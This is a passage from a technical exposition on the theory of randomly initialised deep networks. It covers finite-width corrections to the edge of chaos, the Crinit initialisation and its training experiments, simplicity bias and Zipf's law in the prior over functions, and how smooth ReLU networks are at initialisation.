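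The solution depends on the activation function. The variance of the signal relative to q² grows as 5L/N for ReLU, 2L/N for a linear network, and 2L/(3N) for tanh with σ_w² = 1 and no biases. In a tanh network with a steady signal q*, F′ is below 1 at q*, so each layer damps the fluctuations from earlier layers, and the signal size varies by an amount of order 1/√N at any depth.

Hanin (2022) made the expansion rigorous in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*. At fixed depth, the fourth cumulant is of order 1/N, the sixth of order 1/N² and the eighth of order 1/N³, while the odd cumulants are zero. The neurons in a layer are dependent because they share the random variance Q_ℓ, but the dependence is weak enough that these orders are the same as for independent neurons. The leading-order equation for each cumulant involves only cumulants of the same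 or lower order in the previous layer, so one can solve the equations in turn.

Each power of 1/N tends to come with a power of L, which is why Hanin calls L/N the effective depth. For ReLU, the exact ratio of the mean of Q² to the square of the mean of Q is (1 + 5/N)^L, which *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (2026) restates in equivalent form. The first-order expansion gives 1 + 5L/N. At N = 100 and L = 5, the exact ratio is 1.28 and the first-order value is 1.25. At L = 50 they are 11.5 and 3.5, so the first correction is no longer enough.

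*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* treats networks whose ratio of depth to width, L/N, is near zero as not really deep, and uses the first-order theory for small positive ratios. With skip connections, networks remain trainable and the theory remains accurate at larger ratios.

Rigorous results for growing depth involve the same ratio. For bounded activation functions such as tanh, and for a suitable range of variances, Celli bounds the distance to the Gaussian limit at a single input by a quantity of order L/N, even when the weights are not Gaussian. Guarantees that cover all inputs at once have so far needed more width. Dick and colleagues bound the steepest slope of tanh networks with the Glorot rule on a unit cube of inputs. Their bound does not grow with depth if the width is at least of order L³, with further factors for the input dimension and the failure probability, whereas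 multiplying together the largest stretch of each layer would give a bound that grows exponentially. Their proof leaves open whether this much width is necessary.

### The distance between two inputs

The log-normal law for one input does not help predict yes-or-no labels, because multiplying an output by a positive factor never changes its sign. Labels at several inputs depend on the correlations between the outputs, so the finite-width theory also has to track the distances between inputs as they pass through the network.

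Caesar did this for two nearby inputs. Let D_ℓ be the variance of the difference between their pre-activations in one network, given the layer before. Linearising the activation function gives

$$D_{\ell+1} = D_\ell\,B_\ell, \qquad B_\ell = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(\eta_j\,\phi'(z_j)\big)^2,$$

where the η_j are the differences at each neuron, scaled to variance 1. At infinite width the factor B_ℓ equals χ₁ = σ_w²P, with P = E[φ′(√q* ζ)²], so ln D changes by ln χ₁ in every layer. At finite width ln D performs a random walk with

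$$\text{drift} = \ln\chi_1 + \frac{a_1}{N}, \qquad \text{variance per layer} = \frac{b_1}{N}.$$

The coefficient a₁ is

$$a_1 = \tfrac12\Big(1-\frac{3P_4}{P^2}\Big) + N\Big[g'\,\big(\mathbb{E}[x] + 2q^*\,\mathbb{E}[r^2]\big) + \tfrac12\,g''\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]\Big], \qquad g = \ln P.$$

Here P₄ = E[φ′⁴], the primes on g denote derivatives with respect to q at q*, x is the deviation of the signal size from q*, and r is the correlation across neurons between the signal and the difference. The first term is the largest and comes from taking the logarithm of a fluctuating average, as in the calculation for one input. For ReLU it gives the same −5/2. The other terms arise because the slopes φ′ depend on the signal, which also fluctuates. For tanh on the infinite-width edge at σ_b² = 0.05, a₁ is −1.68 and b₁ is 3.99.

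To check the formula, Caesar simulated random networks without drawing any weight matrices. Let δ_i be the difference at neuron i. Given one layer, the pairs (z_i, δ_i) in the next layer are independent draws from a two-dimensional Gaussian whose variances and covariance are averages over the earlier layer, so sampling these pairs layer by layer is exact at any width. For tanh networks of width 64 and 256, the measured drift agreed with a₁/N to within 2% along the edge, for q* between 0.02 and 1. The formula failed at width 16 with a very small signal, where the signal size takes about as many layers to settle as there are neurons in a layer.

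A typical distance keeps its size when the drift is zero. Since a₁ is negative, this requires χ₁ above 1 and so a larger weight variance. For tanh with σ_b² = 0.05, the edge moves by about 8/N. At width 64 the formula gives a shift from σ_w² = 1.76 to 1.88, and the shift in simulation was slightly larger, 0.14 compared with the formula's 0.12. Without biases the shift is of order 1/√N, which moves the edge from σ_w² = 1 to 1.31 at width 64 and to 1.13 at width 256. With orthogonal weights, which remove much of the noise, the measured shift was about four times smaller.

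A tanh network of width 64 initialised on the edge of chaos calculated for infinite width is therefore typically in the ordered phase. At σ_b² = 0.05, the typical squared distance between two inputs' representations shrinks 14-fold over 100 layers. This corresponds to a depth scale of 38 layers (the depth over which the distance shrinks by a factor of e), whereas the infinite-width theory gives an infinite depth scale.

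Gradients follow the same walk as small input differences. A matrix and its transpose have the same singular values, so the two change size by factors with the same distribution when their directions are random. Unlike the infinite-width derivation, this argument does not assume that forward and backward weights are independent. In simulations at width 64, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 0.08 times its value at the output on the infinite-width edge and 0.83 times on the corrected edge. The gradient of a classification loss on MNIST images behaved the same way.

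Pairs of inputs to the same network share its weights, so their distances are correlated. In 1,000 tanh networks with 200 layers of 64 neurons, Caesar attributed about 40% of the variance of ln D to differences between networks and the rest to differences between pairs within a network. The distance shrank for 93% of pairs.

The ratio L/N also limits how well the output preserves similarities between inputs. Caesar measured how much information about input similarity survives L layers. Tanh networks with a small enough signal kept about ½ log₂(1 + 1.2N/L) bits per pair of inputs. At 40 layers, they kept 0.81 bits at width 64 and 2.01 bits at width 512. ReLU networks initialised with the He rule kept 0.36 and 1.24 bits at the same widths.

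### Typical and mean distances disagree about the edge

If ln D is approximately Gaussian with drift a₁/N and variance b₁/N per layer, the mean of D grows at a rate of about (a₁ + b₁/2)/N. This rate is zero for ReLU, because a₁ = −5/2 and b₁/2 = 5/2 cancel, and about +0.32/N for tanh at σ_b² = 0.05. On the infinite-width edge, the distance therefore shrinks in most tanh networks, but its average over all of them grows because a few enlarge it greatly.

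The weight variance that preserves the typical distance is above the infinite-width edge, while the one that preserves the mean distance is below it. A single network will usually show the typical behaviour, so the higher variance is the relevant one for initialisation.

This explains a disagreement in earlier work. Two theoretical calculations had found no shift in the edge at order 1/N, while simulations placed the transition at a larger weight variance. Caesar points out that the calculations averaged over networks, whereas the simulations followed networks one at a time. The calculations also used a series in L/N. At a fixed depth, a displaced edge multiplies distances by e^(cL/N) ≈ 1 + cL/N, where c is a constant. This looks like a small correction to the kernel, and it can be recognised as a displacement only when L is comparable to N, where the first few terms of the series are no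 longer enough.

### Does the correction improve training?

Crinit, short for critical initialisation, is the rule that Caesar built from these results. For tanh it has four steps:

1. Choose the steady signal q* from the depth, using the limit κL ≈ 2 described in the last section.
2. Set σ_w² = e^(−a₁/N)/P(q*), which is the infinite-width value multiplied by the finite-width correction.
3. Set σ_b² = q* − σ_w² E[φ(√q* ζ)²]. If this is negative, use the corrected edge without biases instead.
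4. Give the first-layer weights a variance of (q* − σ_b²)/n, so that standardised inputs produce the steady signal in the first hidden layer.

At width 64 and 32 layers, the correction changes σ_w² from 1.466 to 1.498 and σ_b² from 0.013 to 0.0065. At 96 layers, it changes σ_w² from 1.244 to 1.311 and σ_b² from 0.0021 to 0. Crinit replaces ReLU with a leaky ReLU whose slope depends on the depth.

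The main test is the MNIST experiment from the last section, with 100 networks of width 64 per rule. The networks had no normalisation or skip connections, and each trained for 936 steps of SGD with momentum, at a learning rate selected from three in a pilot run. In the table, "steps" is the average number needed to reach 85% training accuracy, and the last column is the number of networks that reached it. "Typical-preserving" rules change σ_w² just enough to keep the typical size of a single signal constant, ignoring the saturation of tanh.

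| Initialisation | Accuracy, 32 layers | Steps, 32 layers | Accuracy, 96 layers | Reached 85%, 96 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **tanh, Gaussian weights** | | | | |
| LeCun | 94.4% | 257 | 71.3% | 10 |
| He | 93.9% | 234 | 56.7% | 0 |
| Typical-preserving | 94.5% | 247 | 74.4% | 18 |
| Infinite-width edge | 95.1% | 164 | 89.3% | 88 |
| Crinit | 95.2% | 159 | 90.3% | 91 |
| **tanh, orthogonal weights** | | | | |
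| σ_w² = 1 | 95.4% | 168 | 94.3% | 100 |
| Crinit | 95.8% | 95 | 95.5% | 100 |
| **ReLU family** | | | | |
| ReLU, He | 91.0% | 573 | 49.1% | 0 |
| ReLU, typical-preserving | 92.0% | 495 | 48.0% | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, Crinit | 94.0% | 211 | 92.5% (79 networks) | 79 |

Most of Crinit's gain comes from the choice of q* and the change to the first layer, not from the 1/N correction. The "infinite-width edge" row, which leaves out only the correction, is already 18 percentage points above LeCun's rule at 96 layers. Adding the correction raised accuracy by another 0.9 points, with a standard error of 1.2, so the data don't show that it helps at that depth.

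Caesar compared 1,000 pairs of 32-layer networks, each pair consisting of one corrected and one uncorrected network with the same random seed. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.02 percentage points, but the corrected networks needed 4% fewer steps to reach 85% accuracy. At the same depth and a width of 32, where the correction is twice as large, it reduced the number of steps by 11% and again left accuracy unchanged.

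A second set of experiments, on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, isolated the effect of the first layer. Here Caesar also tuned the weight variance of the standard rules. For tanh networks without biases, the tuned variance was 1.41 at 32 layers and 1.19 at 96. These values lie on either side of the predicted 1.31 and well above LeCun's 1. The table gives test accuracy after ten epochs for 96-layer networks with Gaussian weights.

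| Setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best standard rule at its usual variance | 77.0% |
| Tuned variance, no biases | 84.0% |
| Tuned variance with Crinit's first layer | 85.9% |
| Infinite-width edge with Crinit's first layer | 86.1% |
| Crinit | 86.0% |

One of the 50 networks with tuned variance failed to train. At half the learning rate, none failed and the average was 85.4%, so Crinit has a modest advantage over a well-tuned standard rule.

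Smaller first-layer weights help for a reason unrelated to the function that the network computes before training. An SGD update does not scale with the weight it changes, so smaller weights change faster in proportion to their size. In a smaller test with 96 layers, Caesar produced the same initial signals by shrinking the inputs instead of the first-layer weights. Validation accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 84.6% with smaller weights. This 2.1-point difference comes from the size of the training steps relative to the weights.

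In the ReLU rows, accuracy at 96 layers stayed below 50% even with the correction, so preserving the typical signal is not enough to make a deep network trainable. Raising σ_w² from 2 to 2.08 offsets the downward drift at width 64, but in a ReLU network without biases it rescales all the signals by the same factor and leaves the correlations between inputs unchanged.

At width 32 and 96 layers, where L/N = 3, even Crinit's tanh networks reached only 66.0%, and those on the infinite-width edge reached 68.4%. On the infinite-width edge, distances and gradients shrink too much in a typical network of this shape. On the corrected edge without biases, the signal is large enough for tanh to compress the differences between inputs. Raising the bias variance would not help, because it would make the signal even larger. The depth-matched leaky ReLU averaged 89.4% at this width over the 78 of 100 networks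 that did not diverge.

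## Sampling networks to see which functions are common

With more than a few inputs, one has to estimate the probability of a particular labelling. The direct way is to draw many random networks and count how often each function appears. This also works for networks that are too narrow or too deep for the wide-network theory.

### The procedure

1. Choose a finite set of m inputs and fix their order.
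2. Draw all the weights and biases at random.
3. Run the network on every input and write down the labels as a string of m zeros and ones. The string stands for the function.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The share of draws that produce a given string estimates its P(f).
5. Rank the strings from most to least common, and compute a measure of complexity for each.

The standard test case, described in the first section, has seven input bits, which give 128 input strings and 2^128 possible functions. The network should be able to compute most of these functions, because otherwise the counts partly reflect which functions it cannot compute. Mingard and colleagues proved that one hidden layer of 64 ReLU neurons with biases is enough to compute all of them.

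Valle Pérez and colleagues used two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and drew up to 10^10 sets of parameters, from Gaussian and uniform distributions with several variances. The probability of a function fell with its rank r as

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r\,\ln(2^{128})} = \frac{1}{88.7\,r}.$$

This is a form of Zipf's law. It has no adjustable parameters, since the factor 88.7 only makes the probabilities add up to one. If the law holds over the whole range, the most common function has a probability of about 0.01 and the rarest about 3 × 10^−41.

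Most of that range is extrapolated. In 10^10 draws, a function ranked below about the hundred-millionth should appear less than once on average. By the same formula, the functions ranked above that point account for only about a fifth of the total probability.

Changing the distribution of the parameters made little difference to the curve. For ReLU networks in particular, the overall scale of the weights has no effect on the labels if there are no biases. If there are biases, only their size relative to the weights matters.

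### Lempel–Ziv complexity

To test whether the common functions are simple, Valle Pérez and colleagues needed a measure of simplicity. The ideal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that prints the string. No algorithm can compute K for every string, so they used Lempel–Ziv complexity, based on a 1976 algorithm by Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv.

The algorithm reads the string from left to right and cuts it into words. Each word is the shortest stretch that has not appeared earlier, so the algorithm cuts a regular string into fewer, longer words than an irregular one.

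| String | Words | Number of words |
|---|---|---|
| 0101010101010101 | 0 · 1 · 01010101010101 | 3 |
| 0110100010111001 | 0 · 1 · 10 · 100 · 0101 · 1100 · 1 | 7 |

In the first string, everything after the first two bits repeats what came two places earlier, so a single word covers the rest. (The last word may be a repeat, because the string ends there.) If N_w counts the words, the complexity of a string x of length m is

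$$K_{LZ}(x) = \log_2 m \cdot \tfrac12\big[N_w(x) + N_w(x \text{ reversed})\big],$$

except that the two constant strings get the value log₂ m. Both example strings have as many words backwards as forwards, so their complexities are 4 × 3 = 12 and 4 × 7 = 28. A constant string of this length gets 4. Each example contains eight 1s, so a measure based only on the share of 1s could not tell them apart.

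In 10^8 draws of the 7-bit network, every high-probability function had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, and the highest probability at each complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity increased. Valle Pérez and colleagues found the same pattern with other measures, including the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function. Going from no hidden layers to two produced more complex functions, probably because the network could compute more functions. Adding layers beyond two shifted the distribution towards simpler functions.

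### Why a common function must be simple

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this pattern with a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis published in 2018 for input–output maps in general:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b}.$$

Here K̃ is a computable approximation to Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f. For a neural network, the map is the parameter-function map. Earlier applications included the map from RNA sequences to folded structures.

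The bound comes from algorithmic information theory, the study of how briefly a program can describe an object. Suppose a short program can run the map. With the parameters rounded to finite precision, the program can go through every setting, compute each function and tabulate the probabilities. From this table it can build a code that gives common functions short codewords, of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. The program and the codeword together describe f completely, so

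$$K(f) \le \log_2\frac{1}{P(f)} + c, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad P(f) \le 2^{-K(f)+c},$$

where c is roughly the length of the program. Running the program would take an absurdly long time, but only its length enters the argument. A function with probability 1/128, for example, needs only about seven bits beyond the description of the network.

The bound implies that common functions must have short descriptions, but functions with short descriptions can also be rare. The bound would hold even if all 2^128 functions were equally likely, so it does not prove that networks favour any functions, as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge. It implies only that any strong preference must be for simple functions.

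The bound also rests on several conditions:

- The description of the map must be much shorter than that of a typical function.
- Many parameter settings must give the same function.
- The number of possible functions must be large.
- The map must be nonlinear.
- The map must not act like a pseudorandom number generator, which turns a short seed into a string that looks random.

The last condition matters because the practical form of the bound replaces Kolmogorov complexity with Lempel–Ziv complexity, which can be computed. A pseudorandom string has low Kolmogorov complexity but high Lempel–Ziv complexity, so a map that often produced such strings would break this form of the bound. As evidence that the condition holds, Valle Pérez and colleagues report that no function in their samples had both a high probability and a high Lempel–Ziv complexity.

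Mingard and colleagues list further limits of the bound. It has been proved only for true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large, so nobody fully understands why it works so well for 128-bit strings. The bound also depends mainly on the function and only weakly on the network, so it is a poor guide to differences between architectures.

### Label balance

The first section's theorem, that a threshold neuron without a bias is equally likely to produce any number of 1s, does prove a preference for lopsided functions. These functions are also simple, because a function with t 1s is an "or" of t clauses that each pick out one input, so it needs at most nt − 1 logical connectives.

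Some functions are also more likely than others with the same number of 1s. Among the 7-bit functions that output 1 for 64 of the 128 inputs, the seven that Mingard and colleagues drew most often each copy one input bit. With five input bits, such a function was about ten times as likely as the average function with the same number of 1s when the weights were Gaussian, and about three times as likely when they were uniform.

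Mingard and colleagues proved that, for any set of inputs, each hidden layer added to an infinitely wide ReLU network without biases makes the labels more lopsided on average, as measured by their entropy, unless all the inputs are already perfectly correlated. This happens because each ReLU layer raises the correlations between inputs. With biases, the result holds for a large enough bias variance or after enough layers.

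The size of this effect is easy to work out when every pair of inputs has the same output correlation ρ. The output at input i can then be written as

$$f_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,g + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where g is a Gaussian number shared by all inputs and the ε_i are independent. In a single network g is fixed, and each input gets the label 1 with probability p = Φ(g√(ρ/(1−ρ))), where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. At ρ = 1/2 this is Φ(g), which is uniform between 0 and 1. Two random strings of 0s and 1s have a correlation of about 1/2, which fits the exact result for the threshold neuron. With inputs coded as −1 and 1, ρ is typically near 0, which fits the even split noted there.

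The table applies the formula to a large set of mutually orthogonal inputs in a wide ReLU network under the He rule.

| Hidden layers | Output correlation | Chance that at least 90% of inputs get the same label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 30% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 62% |
| 100 | 0.996 | 94% |

An untrained classifier may put nearly all inputs in one of two classes, even though each class gets half the inputs when averaged over many networks. Emanuele Francazi and colleagues call this initial guessing bias and have shown that it depends on the activation function, the depth and how the data are preprocessed.

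### Settings that remove the preference

Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, objected that the evidence for simplicity bias came only from ReLU networks. They repeated the experiment with inputs coded as −1 and 1, using the same two hidden layers of 40 neurons and 10,000 draws per setting. With ReLU, one function came up in more than 10% of the draws. With the error function as the activation, repeats became rarer as the weight variance grew, and no function appeared twice at σ_w² = 4 without biases.

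A lack of repeats in 10,000 draws is weak evidence that all functions are equally likely. Even if the most common function had a probability of 1 in 100,000, there would usually be no repeats. The kernel shows that this network still produces some functions more often than others. In the wide limit, two inputs that differ in one bit have an output correlation of 0.56 and get the same label with probability 0.69, compared with 0.5 if labels were independent.

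Yang and Salman's case is much stronger for deep networks, where they calculated the kernel instead of counting sampled functions. With 32 layers at the same variances, the outputs are almost independent, as in the deep chaotic tanh networks described earlier. The prior is then uniform over the 2^64 labellings that give opposite inputs opposite labels.

They also proved a weaker statement that holds for every activation function, depth and choice of variances. Any function of inputs coded as −1 and 1 is a weighted sum of products of input bits, such as x₁ or x₁x₃x₄. In a very wide random network, the weights in this sum are independent Gaussian variables, and the variance μ_k of each depends only on the number of bits, k, in its product. The theorem states that

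$$\mu_0 \ge \mu_2 \ge \mu_4 \ge \dots \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu_1 \ge \mu_3 \ge \mu_5 \ge \dots$$

A product of three bits therefore never has a larger variance than a single bit. The theorem allows the two variances to be equal, and in the deep erf network they are. With seven inputs there are 35 products of three bits and seven single bits, so at equal variances the three-bit products account for 55% of the function's total variance and the single bits for 11%. For this reason, Yang and Salman call this a very weak form of simplicity bias.

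Mingard and colleagues replied that these settings lie deep in the chaotic phase. For erf without biases, the edge of chaos is at σ_w² = π/4, or about 0.79. At σ_w² = 4, the growth factor χ₁ is about 1.5. They also sampled tanh networks in both phases and confirmed the effects of depth described earlier. ReLU networks have no comparable chaotic phase, so the effect probably does not occur in them.

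Yang and Salman got the same result when they repeated the experiment with inputs coded as 0 and 1, so the input coding does not explain it. Their objection disproves the claim that every randomly initialised network favours simple functions, but does not undermine the finding for ReLU networks, or for saturating activations at moderate variance and depth.

The preference for simple functions also fades gradually as the weights' standard deviation increases. In a 2025 thesis, Mingard varied it from 1 to 8 in ten-layer tanh networks and estimated that even at 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function.

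### Zipf's law and a possible origin

Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that Zipf's law continues far beyond the ranks they could sample. A threshold neuron with a bias allows a partial check, because mathematicians know exactly how many 7-bit functions it can compute. Mingard and colleagues sampled these functions and found that probability fell with rank to the power −0.85, somewhat more slowly than in Zipf's law. They extended the fitted line until the probabilities summed to one and got 7.6 billion functions, 91% of the true number. For a 5-bit neuron they could sample every function, and the probabilities of the rarest ones departed from the fitted line.

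Mingard's thesis reports that P(f) is proportional to 1/r, where r is the function's rank by probability, across a wide range of models and datasets. With this exponent, each tenfold range of ranks, such as 10 to 100 or a million to ten million, has the same total probability, which is about 2.6% for 7-bit functions. A slightly different exponent would give very different probabilities. If the probability fell as r^−0.8 over all 2^128 functions, the most common one would have a probability of about 4 × 10^−9 instead of 0.01.

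Zipf's law is also consistent with the simplicity-bias bound. The number of strings with complexity K grows as about 2^K, so if simpler functions rank first, a function of complexity K has a rank r of about 2^K. A probability of 2^−K is then proportional to 1/r. Because the number of functions grows with complexity about as fast as the probability of each falls, a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. In the thesis, tanh networks with a standard deviation of 1 had a nearly flat distribution over complexity.

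For the origin of the law in very wide networks, Mingard looks to low-dimensional latent variables, meaning a few random quantities that influence all the outputs, and to kernels that give every pair of inputs the same correlation. The shared variable g above is the simplest example. At ρ = 1/2, the probability of one particular labelling of m inputs with t 1s is

$$P(f) = \int_0^1 p^t(1-p)^{m-t}\,dp = \frac{1}{(m+1)\binom{m}{t}} .$$

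The table compares this with Zipf's law for m = 128. The rarer label is whichever of 0 and 1 appears less often.

| Inputs with the rarer label | Number of functions | P(f) of each | Zipf's law at the last of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 7.8 × 10^−3 | 5.6 × 10^−3 |
| 1 | 256 | 6.1 × 10^−5 | 4.4 × 10^−5 |
| 2 | 16,256 | 9.5 × 10^−7 | 6.8 × 10^−7 |

The probabilities form a staircase whose outer corners lie close to the Zipf line. One shared variable is enough to produce this pattern, and complexity plays no role beyond the balance of the labels. In this example, a function that copies one input bit is no more likely than an irregular function with the same number of 1s. A Zipf-like rank plot therefore shows how unequal the probabilities are, but not which functions are common.

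The thesis then argues that efficient learning requires a prior close to Zipf's law. A flatter prior makes some error on new examples unavoidable, and a steeper one makes the network underfit many target functions.

### Networks that are logical formulas

Mingard's thesis also builds a network whose prior can be partly calculated by hand. It has one hidden layer, and its first-layer weights take only the values −1, 0 and 1. Each hidden neuron's bias is set so that the neuron is active only when every input bit with weight 1 is on and every input bit with weight −1 is off. Bits with weight 0 have no effect. Each hidden neuron therefore computes a logical "and" of its conditions, and the output neuron computes an "or" of the hidden neurons. A random sign can reverse all the labels.

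Ignoring the order of the neurons, each setting of the weights corresponds to exactly one formula in disjunctive normal form, such as "(x₁ and not x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)". A function's complexity is the number of input bits in its shortest such formula, counting repeats. This equals the smallest number of nonzero first-layer weights that can produce the function.

To sample the prior, Mingard draws each first-layer weight uniformly from −1, 0 and 1. With four input bits, 10^8 draws found all but 631 of the 65,536 functions, and constant functions were the most common. A short calculation explains why. A hidden neuron is active on a given input if each of its n weights is either 0 or the matching sign, which has probability (2/3)^n. (Neurons with only zero weights don't count, but these are rare.) The thesis uses α·2^(n−1) neurons, where α is a constant of at least 1, so the expected number of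 active neurons per input is

$$\alpha\, 2^{n-1}\left(\tfrac23\right)^n = \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\tfrac43\right)^n .$$

This number grows with n, so almost every input activates at least one neuron and the "or" is nearly always true. With seven bits and 128 neurons, the chance that a given input activates no neurons is about 0.0005. At least 94% of randomly drawn networks therefore compute a constant function.

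Parity functions, which compute whether an odd number of the first k bits are on, are much rarer than functions of the same complexity with only a few 1s. Flipping any one of these k bits changes the answer, so every neuron that isn't blank must specify all k of them correctly. The thesis shows that the probability of a parity function falls as 2^(−cαk2^(n−1)), where c is a constant. Parity functions are therefore an example of fairly simple functions with very low probability, which the bound allows.

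Valle Pérez and colleagues argued that once a network can compute every function, adding parameters should hardly change P(f). In the formula model, however, wider networks favour constant functions more strongly, because the width factor α appears in the exponent. This may be specific to the model, since its output is an "or" that does not scale down each neuron's contribution as the width grows.

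### Common sources of error

The smallest nonzero probability that M draws can give as an estimate is 1/M. A function that appeared only once may be far less probable than this, because it may be one of a vast number of equally rare functions and have been drawn by luck. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore removed functions that appeared only once from their complexity plots. Estimating a probability to within about 10% takes roughly 100 appearances, so a function with probability 10^−8 requires about 10^10 draws. The share of draws whose function appeared only once is a useful estimate of the total probability of all functions not yet seen.

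For larger sets of inputs, almost every draw gives a new string, so counting becomes impractical, but the Gaussian-process limit can be used instead. For ten images of handwritten digits, Valle Pérez and colleagues found close agreement between 10^7 draws from a network with hidden layers of 784 neurons and 10^7 draws from its Gaussian process. For 1,000 images they had to approximate the probabilities, and two standard approximations gave logarithms that differed by up to about 10%. If all labellings of 1,000 images were equally likely, each would have a natural log-probability of −693. A 10% error in that logarithm would change the probability by a factor of about 10^30, so such estimates are useful only for comparing probabilities that differ by more than this.

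**Input coding and order.** The coding of the inputs affects the prior, while the order in which they are listed affects only the measured complexity. For example, when four-bit inputs are listed in binary order, the functions that copy the first or last bit have a Lempel–Ziv complexity of 12, and those that copy either middle bit have 16. All four functions are equally likely in a random network, because every bit has the same distribution of weights. If the inputs were listed in a shuffled order, all four would look irregular.

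Whether the rarity of parity counts as simplicity bias or as an exception to it depends on how complexity is measured. Listed in binary order, the outputs of the four-bit parity function form the string 0110100110010110. This string has a Lempel–Ziv complexity of 28, the same as the irregular string in the earlier example, and the function's shortest formula in disjunctive normal form contains 32 literals. But a one-line program can compute the function. It is therefore worth checking any result against at least two measures of complexity.

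## Measuring how smooth the random function is

Sampling can rank functions only when there are few enough inputs to list. A black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 bits, so there are 2^784 possible images, far too many to label. But one can still measure how quickly a network's output changes as its input changes.

### The nearest input with a different label

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, asked how many bits of an input one must flip before a wide random network changes its label. With bits coded as −1 and 1, the average distance from an input to the nearest one with a different label is, for large n,

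$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi F'(1)\ln n}} .$$

Here F(t) is the correlation between the outputs at two inputs whose own correlation is t, and F′(1) is its slope at t = 1. For ReLU networks the slope is at most 1, and it equals 1 under the He rule without biases. With a slope of 1 and n = 784, the distance is 4.33 bits. For a Boolean function chosen uniformly at random, flipping a single bit is almost always enough to change the output.

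The proof compares the number of inputs at a given distance with the chance that any one of them has a different label. Suppose the output at x is z standard deviations above zero. An input y that differs from x in h bits has an input correlation of 1 − 2h/n with it, so for small h/n their outputs have a correlation of about 1 − 2hF′(1)/n. Given the output at x, the output at y is Gaussian with mean close to z and variance close to 4hF′(1)/n (in units of the output's variance). It is negative with probability of about exp(−nz²/(8F′(1)h)). There are roughly exp(½ h ln n) inputs at distance h when h is near √n, so the expected number with a different label is about

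$$\exp\!\left[\tfrac12 h\ln n - \frac{n z^2}{8F'(1)h}\right].$$

The exponent changes sign at h* = (z/2)√(n/(F′(1) ln n)). The expected number of such inputs grows without limit above h* and tends to zero below it, so almost no network has such an input below h*. Averaging h* over z, whose mean absolute value is √(2/π), gives the formula.

A large expected number doesn't guarantee that a typical network has such an input, since a few networks could have most of them. The evidence that typical networks do comes from simulations in which De Palma and colleagues searched 1,000 random networks with two hidden layers at each of several values of n. They measured a constant of 0.405, compared with the predicted 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

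Changing the label by flipping bits in a random order takes many more flips. Each flip changes the output by a random amount with variance 4F′(1)/n, so about n/4 flips are needed for the total change to match the output's typical size. In simulations, the label changed after about 0.33n flips.

| Input bits n | Nearest different label | Random flips to a different label |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 | 33 |
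| 784 | 4.3 | 259 |
| 10,000 | 13.1 | 3,300 |
| Any n, uniformly random function | 1 | 2 |

The distance varies widely around these averages because it is proportional to the size of the output at x. In an exhaustive search at n = 100, 38% of random inputs were a single flip away from a different label.

For other activation functions the dependence on n is the same, but F′(1) can grow exponentially with depth. In a chaotic tanh network with a growth factor χ₁ of 1.10, fifty layers multiply F′(1) by about 117 and divide the distance by about 11. At n = 784 the formula then gives a distance of less than one bit, so it no longer applies and single-bit flips often change the label.

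For ReLU under the He rule, the formula doesn't depend on depth, even though deep ReLU networks are nearly constant. The discrepancy arises because the theorem holds depth fixed while n grows and neglects a term of order (1 − t)^(3/2) that accumulates with each layer. For n = 784 and two inputs four bits apart, this term halves the squared difference between their outputs after about 26 layers, so the formula underestimates the distance in deeper networks.

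### Counting linear pieces

A ReLU neuron is linear on either side of zero, so a ReLU network computes a continuous function made of linear pieces. With a single input, the function's graph consists of straight segments joined at kinks, and each kink occurs where some neuron's pre-activation crosses zero.

With carefully chosen weights, the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions of Ternary ReLU* (2025) restates a 2014 construction by Montúfar and colleagues that yields at least 100,000 pieces from one input and five hidden layers of ten neurons. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that with random weights, the average number of pieces along a line segment is proportional to the total number of neurons, whatever the depth, so the same fifty neurons give about fifty pieces.

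A neuron can create many kinks only if its pre-activation crosses zero many times, which requires large or carefully coordinated slopes in the earlier layers. Random weights rarely provide either. Hanin and Rolnick use a sawtooth function to illustrate how fragile networks are when they are built to have exponentially many kinks. The function has 2^k teeth and needs only 3k + 4 neurons, but adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the network's weights and biases removed most of the teeth.

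Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, found the constant of proportionality for networks with one input, the He variance and nonzero biases. As the width grows, the expected number of kinks on the whole line approaches exactly one per neuron. Their proof applies the earlier rule for the signs of two correlated Gaussian variables to a neuron's pre-activations at x and x + ε. The kernel recursion gives their correlation for small ε, and dividing the probability of a sign change by ε gives the density of zero crossings for a neuron in layer ℓ:

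$$\rho_\ell(x) = \frac{s_\ell}{\pi\,(x^2+s_\ell^2)}, \qquad s_\ell = \sigma_b\sqrt{\ell/2}.$$

This is a Cauchy density, whose integral is 1. On average, half of the layer's kinks lie within s_ℓ of the origin. Because s_ℓ grows with depth, kinks from deeper layers tend to lie further out, and fewer fall in any given interval centred on the origin. With σ_b = 1, the average number of kinks per neuron between −1 and 1 is 0.61 in the first layer, 0.36 in the fifth and 0.09 in the hundredth.

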